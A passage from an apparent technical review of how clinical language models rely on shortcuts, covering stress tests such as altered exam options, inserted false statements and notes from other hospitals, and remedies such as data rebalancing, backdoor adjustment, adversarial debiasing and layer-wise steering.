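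The change of format affected the students most clearly. After reading a summary instead of the original vignette, they recommended home care over 30% more and further resources about 20% less. The models' average advice hardly changed. This steadier advice may not be better, because the summaries contained only the simulated patient's answers to questions and could omit an important finding that the simulated doctor never asked about. A reader would then have good reason to change the advice. The researchers consider this lost information one possible explanation. Another is that models are better than people at interpreting text written by models.

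The comparison with students suggests that the models' steadiness here could equally be robustness or a failure to notice that something was missing. The students are an imperfect standard, since they were early in their training and often disagreed, but their answers show which edits might have changed the case.

### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Exam questions have an agreed right answer, so researchers can alter them and still score the result. One method replaces the right option with "none of the other answers", which becomes the right answer. A model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar phrase among the options. *None of the Others* (2025) introduced the method on general exams in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model, and some models scored below chance.

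In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on altered questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They changed an answer option in 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the original score |
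|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 10% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 47% |

Even a model that truly reasons could score lower on the modified version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should score the same on both because the clinical reasoning has not changed. Someone who is fairly sure of the right answer can pick it from a list, but choosing "none of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative. Licensing exams also ask for the best of several options, and once the best is gone, the second best may look acceptable. The clinician removed the questions where it was acceptable, but a single reviewer cannot settle every doubtful case.

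People find such questions harder too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) cites a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score dropped from 0.614 to 0.418, or by 32%, when "none of the above" was correct. The two models trained to reason at length before answering (DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) had smaller percentage drops than the students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about the same drop, and the other three models had larger ones. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions and started from a lower score.

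The wording of the new option could also be the problem. *LANTERN* (2026) tested this on general benchmarks by replacing a wrong option with "None of these". Most models then scored slightly higher, whereas replacing the right option lowered scores more than any other change to the questions or options. Both effects were reversed on one benchmark, MUSR. The phrase evidently does not confuse models, but they may avoid choosing it, which would raise scores when it is wrong and lower them when it is right. *None of the Others* plausibly suggests that models avoid such options because these are seldom correct in the text that models learn from.

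The altered questions cannot be used to tell whether a model is avoiding one phrase or matching symptoms to familiar diagnoses. Avoiding a phrase is a shortcut, but it would do little harm in a hospital, where notes do not come with answer options. Matching symptoms to familiar diagnoses would matter much more there.

### Withholding the options

Removing the options altogether avoids the problem with the phrase. The options can also contain clues, as MedNLI's hypotheses do. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview chose correctly 35.6% of the time when given the four options without the question, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on medical ethics (46.8%), where options with phrases like "informed consent" tend to be right and those with phrases like "withhold information from patient" tend to be wrong.

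Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the official one. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. The table shows five of the models. The scores in the last column are approximate because they are derived from the study's figures for cost per correct answer.

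| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 90% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 60% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86% | 49% |
| MedGemma 4B | 79% | 39% |

The two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, lost the most points. MedGemma 27B trailed the leading general models by only three or four points with the options, but by 11 to 17 without them. A hospital that compared the models on the standard exam would have missed most of that difference.

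Guessing explains a small part of the fall. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options for the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% gives k = 76.4%, so random guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 points. Eliminating implausible options probably accounts for much more. This is a legitimate exam skill, but it doesn't help a doctor who has no list of options.

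Some of the answers that the judge rejected may have been reasonable. Exam writers rely on the options to show what kind of answer they want, so a question can become ambiguous without them. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes 20 model answers that rested on a valid alternative reading of an open question, and 12 where the question did not make clear how much detail it required. The same study found that automated judges were often too lenient, accepting answers that contained the expected information along with serious mistakes. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, an independent expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts. This supports the marking, but an answer that differs from the official one can still be defensible. No doctors answered the open questions, so the study cannot show how much of the 31 points comes from the format being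 harder for anyone.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the questions, which are public. They showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded for 26.8% of the questions and the weakest model for 9.3%. However, each model answered between 56% and 71% of all the questions correctly despite being unable to reconstruct them. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the standard scores, although a model may have seen a question that it could not reconstruct.

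Models may reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked open models to explain why each option was right or wrong in questions from the Spanish exam for specialist training. In 38% of its correct answers, Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong option for a wrong reason. The share was 19% for Qwen3-14B, 15% for MedGemma-27B and 13% for Gemma-3-27B. The models were no less confident in these answers than in soundly reasoned ones, so a user could not have identified them by confidence. Asking for reasons also changed some of the answers, so the explanations may not describe how a model answers when it only picks a letter.

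### Adding a false statement

Medical records can contain errors, such as a misremembered rule or a patient's mistaken belief. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,932 medical questions, first in their original form and then with an added sentence that falsely supported a wrong option but was meant to leave the right answer unchanged. Across 11 configurations of models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mean accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On average, the models abandoned 51.5% of their initially correct answers.

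Of the 51.5 points, 45.4 were switches to the option that the false sentence supported, whereas random instability would have scattered the new answers over all the wrong options. Presenting the claim as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure worked best, with a 69.5% success rate.

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers judged a sample of the altered questions and agreed in 84.3% of 89 reviews that the original answer still held. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been defensible, but even if every doubtful question had produced an apparent error, about 36 of the 51.5 points would remain.

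Following the false statement is less clearly a shortcut, because trusting a guideline is usually sensible and a doctor given an invented one might follow it too. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether doctors would. Their second experiment is closer to a real record, which normally contains correct information too. When the prompt included a true statement for the right option and false ones for all the others, mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions. The models still changed 18.7% of their originally correct answers, though the stronger commercial models changed less than 10%.

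The size of the effect also depends on how well the false statement fits the question. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), false content that did not target a particular option lowered accuracy by 8 points in GPT-4.1-Nano (from 66% to 58%) and by 6.8 points on average in small open models. Replacing professional terms with everyday language had much less effect, lowering accuracy by 1.8 points in the small models and not at all in GPT-4.1-Nano.

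### Notes from another hospital

None of these tests used real hospital notes. The most direct test of a note-reading model is to run it at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, using a system that detects self-harm in the short notes nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The system feeds word and phrase counts to a decision-tree classifier, so it is not a neural language model. The researchers trained it on 319,288 notes from a large Melbourne hospital and tested it, unchanged, on 316,877 notes from a regional hospital about 150 km away.

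| | Melbourne, held-out notes | Regional hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 79% | 73% |
| Precision | 79% | 71% |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The decline did not show in AUROC because fewer than 2% of the patients had harmed themselves, and nearly all the others were easy to rule out. AUPRC may slightly understate the decline, since it tends to be higher when self-harm is more common, and self-harm was a little more common at the regional hospital (1.7% against 1.4%). A model trained only on six years of the regional hospital's notes reached an AUPRC of 0.85, so those notes were not inherently harder.

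The system gave a 99% probability of current self-harm for a patient whose note said there were "no new lacerations". The patient had recently left another hospital after cutting a wrist, and the note was full of words that usually accompany current self-harm. The system relied on those words as a shortcut, and could not use the word "no" or tell past events from present ones.

Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, compared the language of the two hospitals. The topics were similar, but the wording differed. On a scale where 1 means identical usage, similarity was 0.82 for single words, 0.63 for two-word phrases and 0.47 for three-word phrases. Police involvement was a more useful sign of self-harm at the regional hospital, while "recent relationship breakdown" was useful only at the Melbourne hospital, whose emergency department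 has its own mental health team. Overdoses also appeared to be more common among patients in the region. Chen and colleagues suggest that large language models might handle differences in wording better, but they did not test any.

In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four BERT-type models (GatorTron, BioMegatron, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on public clinical datasets and tested them on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network. The models' F1 scores for finding medical concepts fell by at least 15%, and their scores for answering questions about the notes fell by at least 35%. GPT-3.5, a general model much older than those in use today, did better on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones. The local notes were therefore not harder for every model, and much of the other four models' decline probably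 came from what they had learned from the public datasets, which could include labelling habits as well as the style of the notes. The local sample was small, with 200 labelled notes.

Newer and larger models have generally lost less performance when tested on records from another hospital. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a model with 24 billion parameters learned to identify illnesses in records from Bern. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when it was tested on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* compared several fine-tuned models on Spanish records from a second hospital. Larger models consistently lost less, with F1 falling by 0.02 for Mixtral-8x7B and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

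However, a model does not have to be large to perform well on outside data. *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance* tested models on records of overdose deaths. BioClinicalBERT, a BERT model with extra training on biomedical and clinical text, scored 0.998 on held-out records and 0.966 on outside ones. Ordinary BERT scored only 0.723 on the outside records. Qwen-3, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored slightly lower than BioClinicalBERT on the held-out records (0.984) and marginally higher on the outside ones (0.968).

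When a model performs worse at a second hospital, the drop combines its unfamiliarity with the new notes and any difference in how hard the notes are. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, separated these effects by keeping the test notes the same and changing the training notes. They pretrained Lang1, a model with 1 billion parameters, partly on records from NYU Langone Health in New York. They then fine-tuned one copy on NYU notes and another on MIMIC-III notes to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and tested both on MIMIC-III. The copy fine-tuned on NYU notes was only 1.2 AUROC points worse than the other. With Llama-3.2-1B, the copy fine-tuned on NYU notes was 2.5 points better, probably because NYU had more labelled examples.

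This is good evidence that a hospital's own notes are not always necessary. But New York and Boston are more alike than Boston and Lahore, and AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients.

Overall scores can also hide the failures that matter most. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports that large language models transferred well between different sets of notes, but Llama-3.3-70B detected 100% of cases of suicidal thoughts in one set and 80% in another. When a model does worse on notes from another hospital, the cause may be a difference in medical specialty. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), a model trained on obstetric and gynaecological notes did worse on notes from elsewhere, and many of its mistakes involved psychiatric notes, where "appropriately dressed" is a routine part of an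 examination. Notes from a different department in the same hospital might have caused the same errors.

### Notes from later years

The Melbourne system performed much better on later notes than on notes from the regional hospital. On 329,655 notes from 2018 to 2021, its AUPRC was still 0.84, although recall fell from 79% to 76%. Rozova and colleagues also measured recall by quarter, which revealed changes that a single score for the whole period would have concealed. Recall dropped around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and then stabilised, but at the regional hospital it kept falling after mid-2020.

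Performance can suffer more over time when a service reorganises. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) used referral notes to predict what child psychiatrists at a Turkish hospital would decide. They trained word-count models on 447 patients from 2013 to 2019 and tested them on 209 from 2022 to 2025, after the mix of referring departments had changed considerably. For decisions about psychosocial support, the AUROC on the later patients was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Predictions about medication were much better. The study does not measure a decline, because its internal scores come from a different mix of patients, and the estimates are imprecise because there were so few cases.

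Medical knowledge changes over time, as documentation does. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current guidelines issued in different years. The newer the guideline, the less often the models chose its recommendation. Accuracy declined steadily instead of dropping at a model's training cutoff, perhaps because fewer texts discuss recent guidelines. A model can therefore choose outdated advice even when the new guideline appeared before its cutoff.

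### Whether newer models are more robust

Newer models are more accurate on ordinary medical exams, and the best ones also seem to lose less accuracy when the exam gets harder. In the 2025 test with "none of the other answers", the two reasoning models lost far less than the others. When the answer options were removed, GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, lost about 24 points, compared with an average loss of 31. Larger models scored 10.1 points higher than smaller ones from the same developer with the options and 13.4 points higher without them, so the standard exam understated their advantage.

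However, a more accurate model can be less robust. In the test with false statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the original questions (83.5%) but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and abandoned 36.1%, so choosing between the two by exam score would favor the model that was more easily misled.

Memorisation of public exams seems to be a smaller problem than feared. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in accuracy between published questions and new ones that experts wrote for the study. However, all five models scored close to the maximum, so a difference would have been hard to detect. They also made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, many of which involved probability calculations or changing knowledge. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer than it seems.

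These studies altered different questions in different ways, so their results do not form a trend. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released more capable models than any they tested. Repeating the 68 altered questions of Bedi and colleagues with current models would be inexpensive, and having doctors answer the original and altered versions would show how much of any remaining drop in accuracy is specific to the models.

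## Methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts

After a stress test exposes a shortcut, a developer can change the training data or training method, select a different trained model, or change how the finished model is used. Most remedies work only if the developer knows which cue is misleading the model.

### Balancing the label across sources

If drug use is more common in one hospital's notes than in another's, the most direct remedy is to make it equally common before training. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 notes each, and 80% of the notes from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B are positive. Downsampling keeps 200 notes for each combination of hospital and label and discards the other 1,200. Upsampling keeps everything and repeats A's negative notes and B's positive notes until each of the four groups has 800. Either way, a note's style no longer predicts its label. A third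 option is to leave the notes alone and give each one a weight,

weight = P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

where Y is the label and Z the source. A's positive notes get 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625 and its negative notes get 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. All three versions require the source of every training note, but not the source of the notes that the model reads later.

Tan and colleagues built a toolkit of 19 algorithms and compared 18 of them, including ordinary training, on BERT models. The table shows worst-group accuracy after they reversed the correlation between source and label. Four of the methods, including upsampling and downsampling, balance the data in some way. The last column gives the best result among the 13 methods that remain after excluding these four and ordinary training.

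| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upsampling | Downsampling | Best of 13 methods without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC (drug use, by hospital) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC-Location (death, by admission route) | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench (death, by sex) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| HateSpeech | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| CivilComments | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
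| MultiNLI | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Downsampling matched or beat the last column on every dataset, even though that column has the advantage of showing the best of 13 results, chosen afterwards. The comparison is less conclusive about whether the other methods could work, because Tan and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, where the shortcut still helps. For CAD, which penalises internal representations that reveal the source, tuning reduced the penalty from the default of 0.1 to 0.001 or less on all six datasets, nearly switching the method off. The test is still realistic, because a developer with no data from a changed setting would face the same problem.

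Another method, GroupDRO, minimises the loss on whichever source the model performs worse on. In this set-up it should do little to discourage the shortcut, because associating each source with its usual label lowers the training loss on both.

Balancing did not fix the mortality models, whose accuracy on MIMIC-Location stayed below the 0.50 expected from guessing. The AUPRC over all notes rose from 0.48 to 0.53 with upsampling and 0.54 with downsampling, but the average AUPRC within the two admission routes stayed at 0.57 with upsampling and fell to 0.54 with downsampling. Balancing therefore reduced the model's tendency to rank patients from one route above those from the other, but did not make it better at predicting which patients on the same route would die. Downsampling also left only about 400 notes for training.

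Surprisingly, discarding data often worked better than repeating it. Tan and colleagues cite similar earlier findings in very large networks. A likely reason is that such a network can memorise the few repeated notes and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

Balancing discards far more notes as the correlation gets stronger. If the two hospitals' rates were 99% and 1%, downsampling would keep only 40 of the 2,000 notes. With thousands of authors instead of two hospitals, many combinations of author and condition would have no notes.

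### Rewriting notes in other caregivers' styles

A developer can try to create the missing combinations. Feder and colleagues did this for discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, using vectors that represent the notes instead of rewritten text:

1. Take a patient, i, whose last progress note and discharge summary came from the same caregiver.
2. Find a patient, j, with similar medications and lab results, whose progress note came from that caregiver but whose discharge summary came from another, c.
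3. Subtract the vector of j's progress note from the vector of j's discharge summary.
4. Add the difference to the vector of i's progress note.

The result is an estimate of the summary that caregiver c would have written about patient i:

x_i(c) = x_i,progress + (x_j,discharge − x_j,progress).

The model then trains on both the real and estimated summaries, each with patient i's label. The method requires the identity of each note's author and structured data on each patient, but only during training. It also assumes that the notes of two similar patients would change in the same way if the same caregiver wrote them. The difference in step 3 includes whatever happened to patient j between the two notes, so a poor match would mix patient j's illness into patient i's record.

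On notes from other institutions, the estimated summaries raised PubMedBERT's precision at finding clinical conditions by more than 7 percentage points and its recall by more than 8. Weighting the notes with the formula above helped less. The summaries did not improve results on MIMIC-III, as one would expect if they removed a cue that works there. Simply asking a language model for extra examples improved results slightly on MIMIC-III but gave the smallest gain on notes from other institutions.

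For text that people can read, Feder and colleagues had a language model rewrite each example in the style of matched ones. They tested this version on restaurant reviews selected so that mentions of food correlated with the rating. When this correlation changed, accuracy was 0.64 with ordinary training, 0.68 with weighting and 0.75 with rewriting.

Rewriting a clinical note is riskier, because the language model may change the medical content along with the style. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 300 notes and tried a safeguard in which a small medical model first lists the terms the larger model must keep.

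| Instruction to the rewriting model | Medical terms kept | New terms, as a share of the original number | Medical concepts kept | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase without changing medical information | 51% | 59% | 56% | 29% |
| Change only the writing style | 47% | 62% | 72% | 38% |
| Rephrase, but keep the listed terms | 79% | 33% | 73% | 26% |

The concept columns count synonyms as the same concept. On this measure, the style instruction kept almost as much as the safeguard did, so many of its apparent losses were harmless rewordings. However, it added more concepts that were not in the original than the safeguard did. Even with the safeguard, more than a quarter of the concepts disappeared. The style instruction simplifies Feder and colleagues' method by leaving out matched patients and vectors, so these figures do not apply to their results on clinical conditions.

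BERT's accuracy at predicting readmission rose from 72.1% to 75.7% with the safeguard. Since the test notes also came from MIMIC-III, this gain is not evidence that the model relied less on shortcuts. The safeguard would preserve any shortcut that consists of medical terms.

### Deleting gender words

Deleting gendered words such as "he" and "woman" takes much less work than rewriting the text and needs no labels. Deleting them along with names and ages ended DeepSeek's tendency to rate women as less urgent on the short *EQUITRIAGE* vignettes.

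Hospital notes are longer and contain more clues to a patient's gender, such as a past pregnancy or a husband. A developer can check whether clues remain in the edited notes by training a small classifier to guess gender from them, as with the deleted timestamp in the kidney injury experiment.

Removing gendered words can also remove useful information. In "He says his wife has diabetes. She takes insulin", replacing "he" and "she" with "they" makes it unclear who takes the insulin. For some conditions, such as urinary tract infection, gender is also legitimate evidence of risk.

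### Backdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment, a method from causal inference, keeps all the notes and all their words. During training, the model receives the source as an extra input, so it can attribute the difference in rates to the source itself instead of to words that are typical of it. At prediction time the model treats the source as unknown and averages over the possibilities:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z),

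where x is the text, the sum runs over the sources z, and P(z) is the share of training notes from each.

In the earlier example, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC-III notes recorded drug use. For a note whose content gave no evidence either way, a model that used style predicted 0.47 or 0.23, depending on the style. If half the notes come from each hospital, the adjusted prediction is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 for both styles. If an ambiguous remark doubles the odds of drug use, the probabilities for the two hospitals rise from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33, and the adjusted prediction is 0.50 for both styles.

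*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* used logistic regression on a fixed representation of each SHAC section. It added an input for each hospital, set to 10 for the section's own hospital and 0 for the other. A large value helps because logistic regression usually penalises large weights, and an input of 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect as an input of 1. The penalty is therefore smaller when the model accounts for the difference in rates through the hospital inputs than through many small weights on words.

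The adjustment made performance steadier. With word-presence vectors, the adjusted model's AUPRC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the unadjusted model's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. With Sentence-BERT embeddings, the adjusted model scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher at the largest shift towards MIMIC-III. When the shift ran the other way, so that the hospitals differed even more than in training, it scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower because it ignored style where style helps.

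The method has not worked as well when all of a model's parameters are trained. Tan and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because in preliminary runs on SHAC it reached a worst-group accuracy of 0.52 after the reversal, against 0.83 for ordinary training. It also did worse on CivilComments and MultiNLI, but better on HateSpeech (0.53 against 0.51) and on mortality by sex (0.39 against 0.28). These runs put the method at a disadvantage because it used default settings while ordinary training used tuned ones. The failures may also occur because a network that can change its representation of the text can encode the hospital there, and so needs the extra input less.

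### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing tries to remove information about a group or source from the model's internal representation. It trains two networks against each other. A discriminator tries to guess the patient's gender, for example, from the representation, while the main model tries to do its own task well and make the discriminator fail. The main model minimises

L_task − λ × L_discriminator,

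where each L is a loss and λ sets how much the discriminator's failure counts.

Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training while pretraining on MIMIC-III notes, then repeated their prediction tasks. The number of significant gaps between groups did not fall much. One reason may be that a classifier trained later on the same representation can still find information that the discriminator missed, as earlier work they cite had observed. The gaps may also have had other causes. For example, the women may have had more complicated illnesses, which would be no easier to detect with their gender hidden.

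The experiments with reversed correlations were no more encouraging. When models predicted death and the correlated attribute was sex, worst-group accuracy was 0.27 with a standard adversarial method and 0.28 with ordinary training. When the attribute was admission route, the figures were 0.36 and 0.37. For predicting drug use on SHAC, accuracy was 0.85 with the adversarial method and 0.83 with ordinary training.

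The method has a more serious problem when the label and the source are correlated. With rates of 80% and 20%, a discriminator given only the correct label could predict the source 80% of the time. To prevent this, the main model would have to discard information about the label. A conditional version avoids the problem by giving the discriminator the label, so the main model has to remove only the information about the source that the label doesn't already provide. This version scored 0.31 for death by sex, a small improvement.

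### Choosing among equally accurate models

If retraining with new random seeds produces models that have similar held-out scores but rely on different shortcuts, a developer can train several, drop any with clearly lower held-out scores, and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This requires no change to the data or training method, but the stress test has to target the right shortcut.

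McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models averaged 28% accuracy on the misleading word-overlap pairs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, choosing the best of 5 models would give about 42% on average, the best of 10 about 46% and the best of 100 about 58%. The actual best was 55%. Most of the expected gain comes from the first 10 models. Some of the best model's lead is due to luck, so the developer should choose the model on one part of the stress test and report its score on another.

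An alternative is to average the models' predictions, but this works poorly when the models share errors. In the two-feature example, the models with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 on the clinical finding had risks of 0.002 and 0.098 at the new hospital. Averaging their scores is the same as using a weight of 0.6, which gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032. This is lower than the mean of the two risks (0.05) but 16 times the risk of the better model.

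Voting can reduce accuracy. If every sentence were equally difficult, a majority vote among 100 models that are each right 28% of the time would almost always be wrong. Averaging cancels differences between models, so it does not remove a shortcut that most of them use.

### Prompts, worked examples and fine-tuning

A hospital using an already trained model can still change the prompt. In their 2025 study of drug use in SHAC, Sakib and colleagues tried adding worked examples, warnings and a request for step-by-step reasoning. In the warning prompt, they instructed the model to judge each behaviour separately, extract only what the note states and answer "none" if the note does not mention drugs. They also fine-tuned a smaller model on labelled MIMIC-III sections. The table shows false positive rates.

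| Model and remedy | Notes with alcohol use | Notes without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three worked examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight worked examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with worked examples | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 |
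| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.3 |

All the methods greatly reduced how often the model falsely reported drug use in patients who drink. But worked examples and warnings lowered the rate by nearly as many percentage points in other patients, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that these prompts made the model less likely to report drug use in any patient, without much weakening its association between alcohol and drugs. Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

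The step-by-step prompt also included the worked examples, so the reasoning itself lowered the rate by about 14 points from the 48.3% seen with worked examples alone, not by 32. The reasoning had a larger effect on Qwen-72B, where the rate among drinkers fell from 62.8% with worked examples to 29.0%. In Med42, a 70-billion-parameter medical version of Llama, the rate fell from 66.9% to 48.3%, while the warning lowered it only to 62.8%.

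Sakib and colleagues report only false positives, so these results do not show how many real cases of drug use the prompts caused the models to miss. The warning in particular could easily cause such misses.

Fine-tuning took about three hours on two graphics processors. However, it needs labelled notes, which can contain the same correlation, as SHAC's training sections probably do. Mentions of alcohol still affected the fine-tuned model's output, and deleting them lowered its rate among drinkers to 26.9%.

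### Trajectory-guided steering

In 2026, Sakib and colleagues proposed a correction that does not require knowing the shortcut. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and the last layer gives every possible next word a score. Applying the same scoring step to earlier layers gives a rough picture of how the model's preference develops. At each layer, the margin is

m = score("Yes") − score("No").

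Trajectory-guided steering compares an early margin, m_early, with the margin at the last layer, m_late. It takes the early margin from just before the layer where the model's uncertainty between the two answers first drops sharply, around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. It then calculates a correction e for each note:

- If both margins favour the same answer and the late one is larger by more than a threshold τ, then e = m_early. This reinforces the answer.
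- If both favour "Yes" but the margin has not grown by that much, then e = −m_early. This opposes the answer.
- In all other cases e = 0, and the answer stands.

The corrected margin is

m′ = m + 2αe,

where α sets the strength. Sakib and colleagues used α = τ = 0.5 for discharge summaries. If the margin goes from 1 to 3, the corrected margin is 3 + 1 = 4. If it goes from 1 to 0.8, the corrected margin is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and "Yes" becomes "No". The idea behind opposing an answer is that, in their data, preferences that later layers failed to strengthen were more often wrong.

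Across the 16 diseases, steering corrected 17.7% of Llama's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because Llama had been right far more often than wrong, this meant roughly 400 errors corrected and 200 new ones introduced. Steering did more harm than good for 5 of the diseases. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose slightly for two diseases.

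It is not entirely clear why reinforcement works. The last layer's scores normally determine the answer, so pushing further in the direction they already favour should not turn "No" into "Yes". Reinforcement may correct answers of "Questionable", which the scoring counted as errors, by raising "Yes" or "No" above that option. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reinforcement also turned 2.4% of the correct answers it acted on into errors. Sakib and colleagues tried forcing the model to choose between "Yes" and "No", but they do not report how many errors that fixed. If it fixed nearly as many as reinforcement did, the layer-by-layer analysis would add little.

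The method also worked on SHAC, where it corrected 78.9% of errors and made 2.7% of correct answers wrong. Removing the mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of the model's answers before steering and 16.8% after. However, SHAC required a higher steering strength, α, because the setting used for discharge summaries made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. A hospital would therefore need some labelled notes of its own to choose α, though it would not need to know the shortcut. It would also need access to the model's internal layers, which providers of commercial models do not usually offer.

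### Conflicting results on step-by-step reasoning

The 2026 study also tested prompting for step-by-step reasoning on the discharge summaries. This corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong, for a net loss of 6,206 correct answers. A year earlier, the same research group had found step-by-step reasoning to be the best prompt. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal.

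The most important difference between the 2025 and 2026 studies is what they counted. Missed cases did not affect the 2025 results, whereas the 2026 study counted a correct "Yes" that changed to "No" as broken. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore have caused many missed cases in the 2025 study without affecting its results.

The models and texts also differed. The 2025 study used models of about 70 billion parameters, gave them worked examples and asked about short social histories that usually contain an explicit answer. The 2026 study used an 8-billion-parameter model without examples, on long discharge summaries, and told it to consider implicit signs of disease. A small model that reasons at length about such signs has many opportunities to infer a diagnosis that the text doesn't support.

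Even so, 47.5% is close to what random guessing between "Yes" and "No" would produce, and poor reasoning alone seems unlikely to do that much damage. Another possible explanation is the scoring. The reasoning prompt asked for the final answer on a separate line in a set format, and responses without a recognisable answer counted as wrong, whereas the researchers excluded such responses to the original prompt. If the small model often ignored the format or ran out of space, many of the "broken" answers may be missing answers. The paper does not report how many answers were missing.

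Neither study shows whether step-by-step reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts without causing other errors. It would help considerably to run the reasoning prompt on SHAC with both sizes of model and count false positives, missed cases and unreadable answers separately. Many current models reason by default before they answer, so the results for older models may not apply to them.

### Whether removing a shortcut costs accuracy

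A remedy can lower the held-out score because the cue was useful on those notes. With log loss, the measure that most language models minimise in training, the size of this cost has an exact form:

best loss without the cue − best loss with the cue = I(Y; cue | rest of the note).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the cue adds about the label once the rest of the note is known. It is close to zero under underspecification, because the rest of the note already contains what the cue would add, and clearly positive under structural failure.

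In the structural version of the heart failure example, where doctors left the finding out of 20 notes, ignoring the phrase lowers accuracy on the held-out test by two points. But when the model is used before any referral, the phrase never appears. A model that relies only on the finding still detects 180 of the 200 cases, while one that relies only on the phrase detects none, so ignoring the phrase raises accuracy in use by 18 points.

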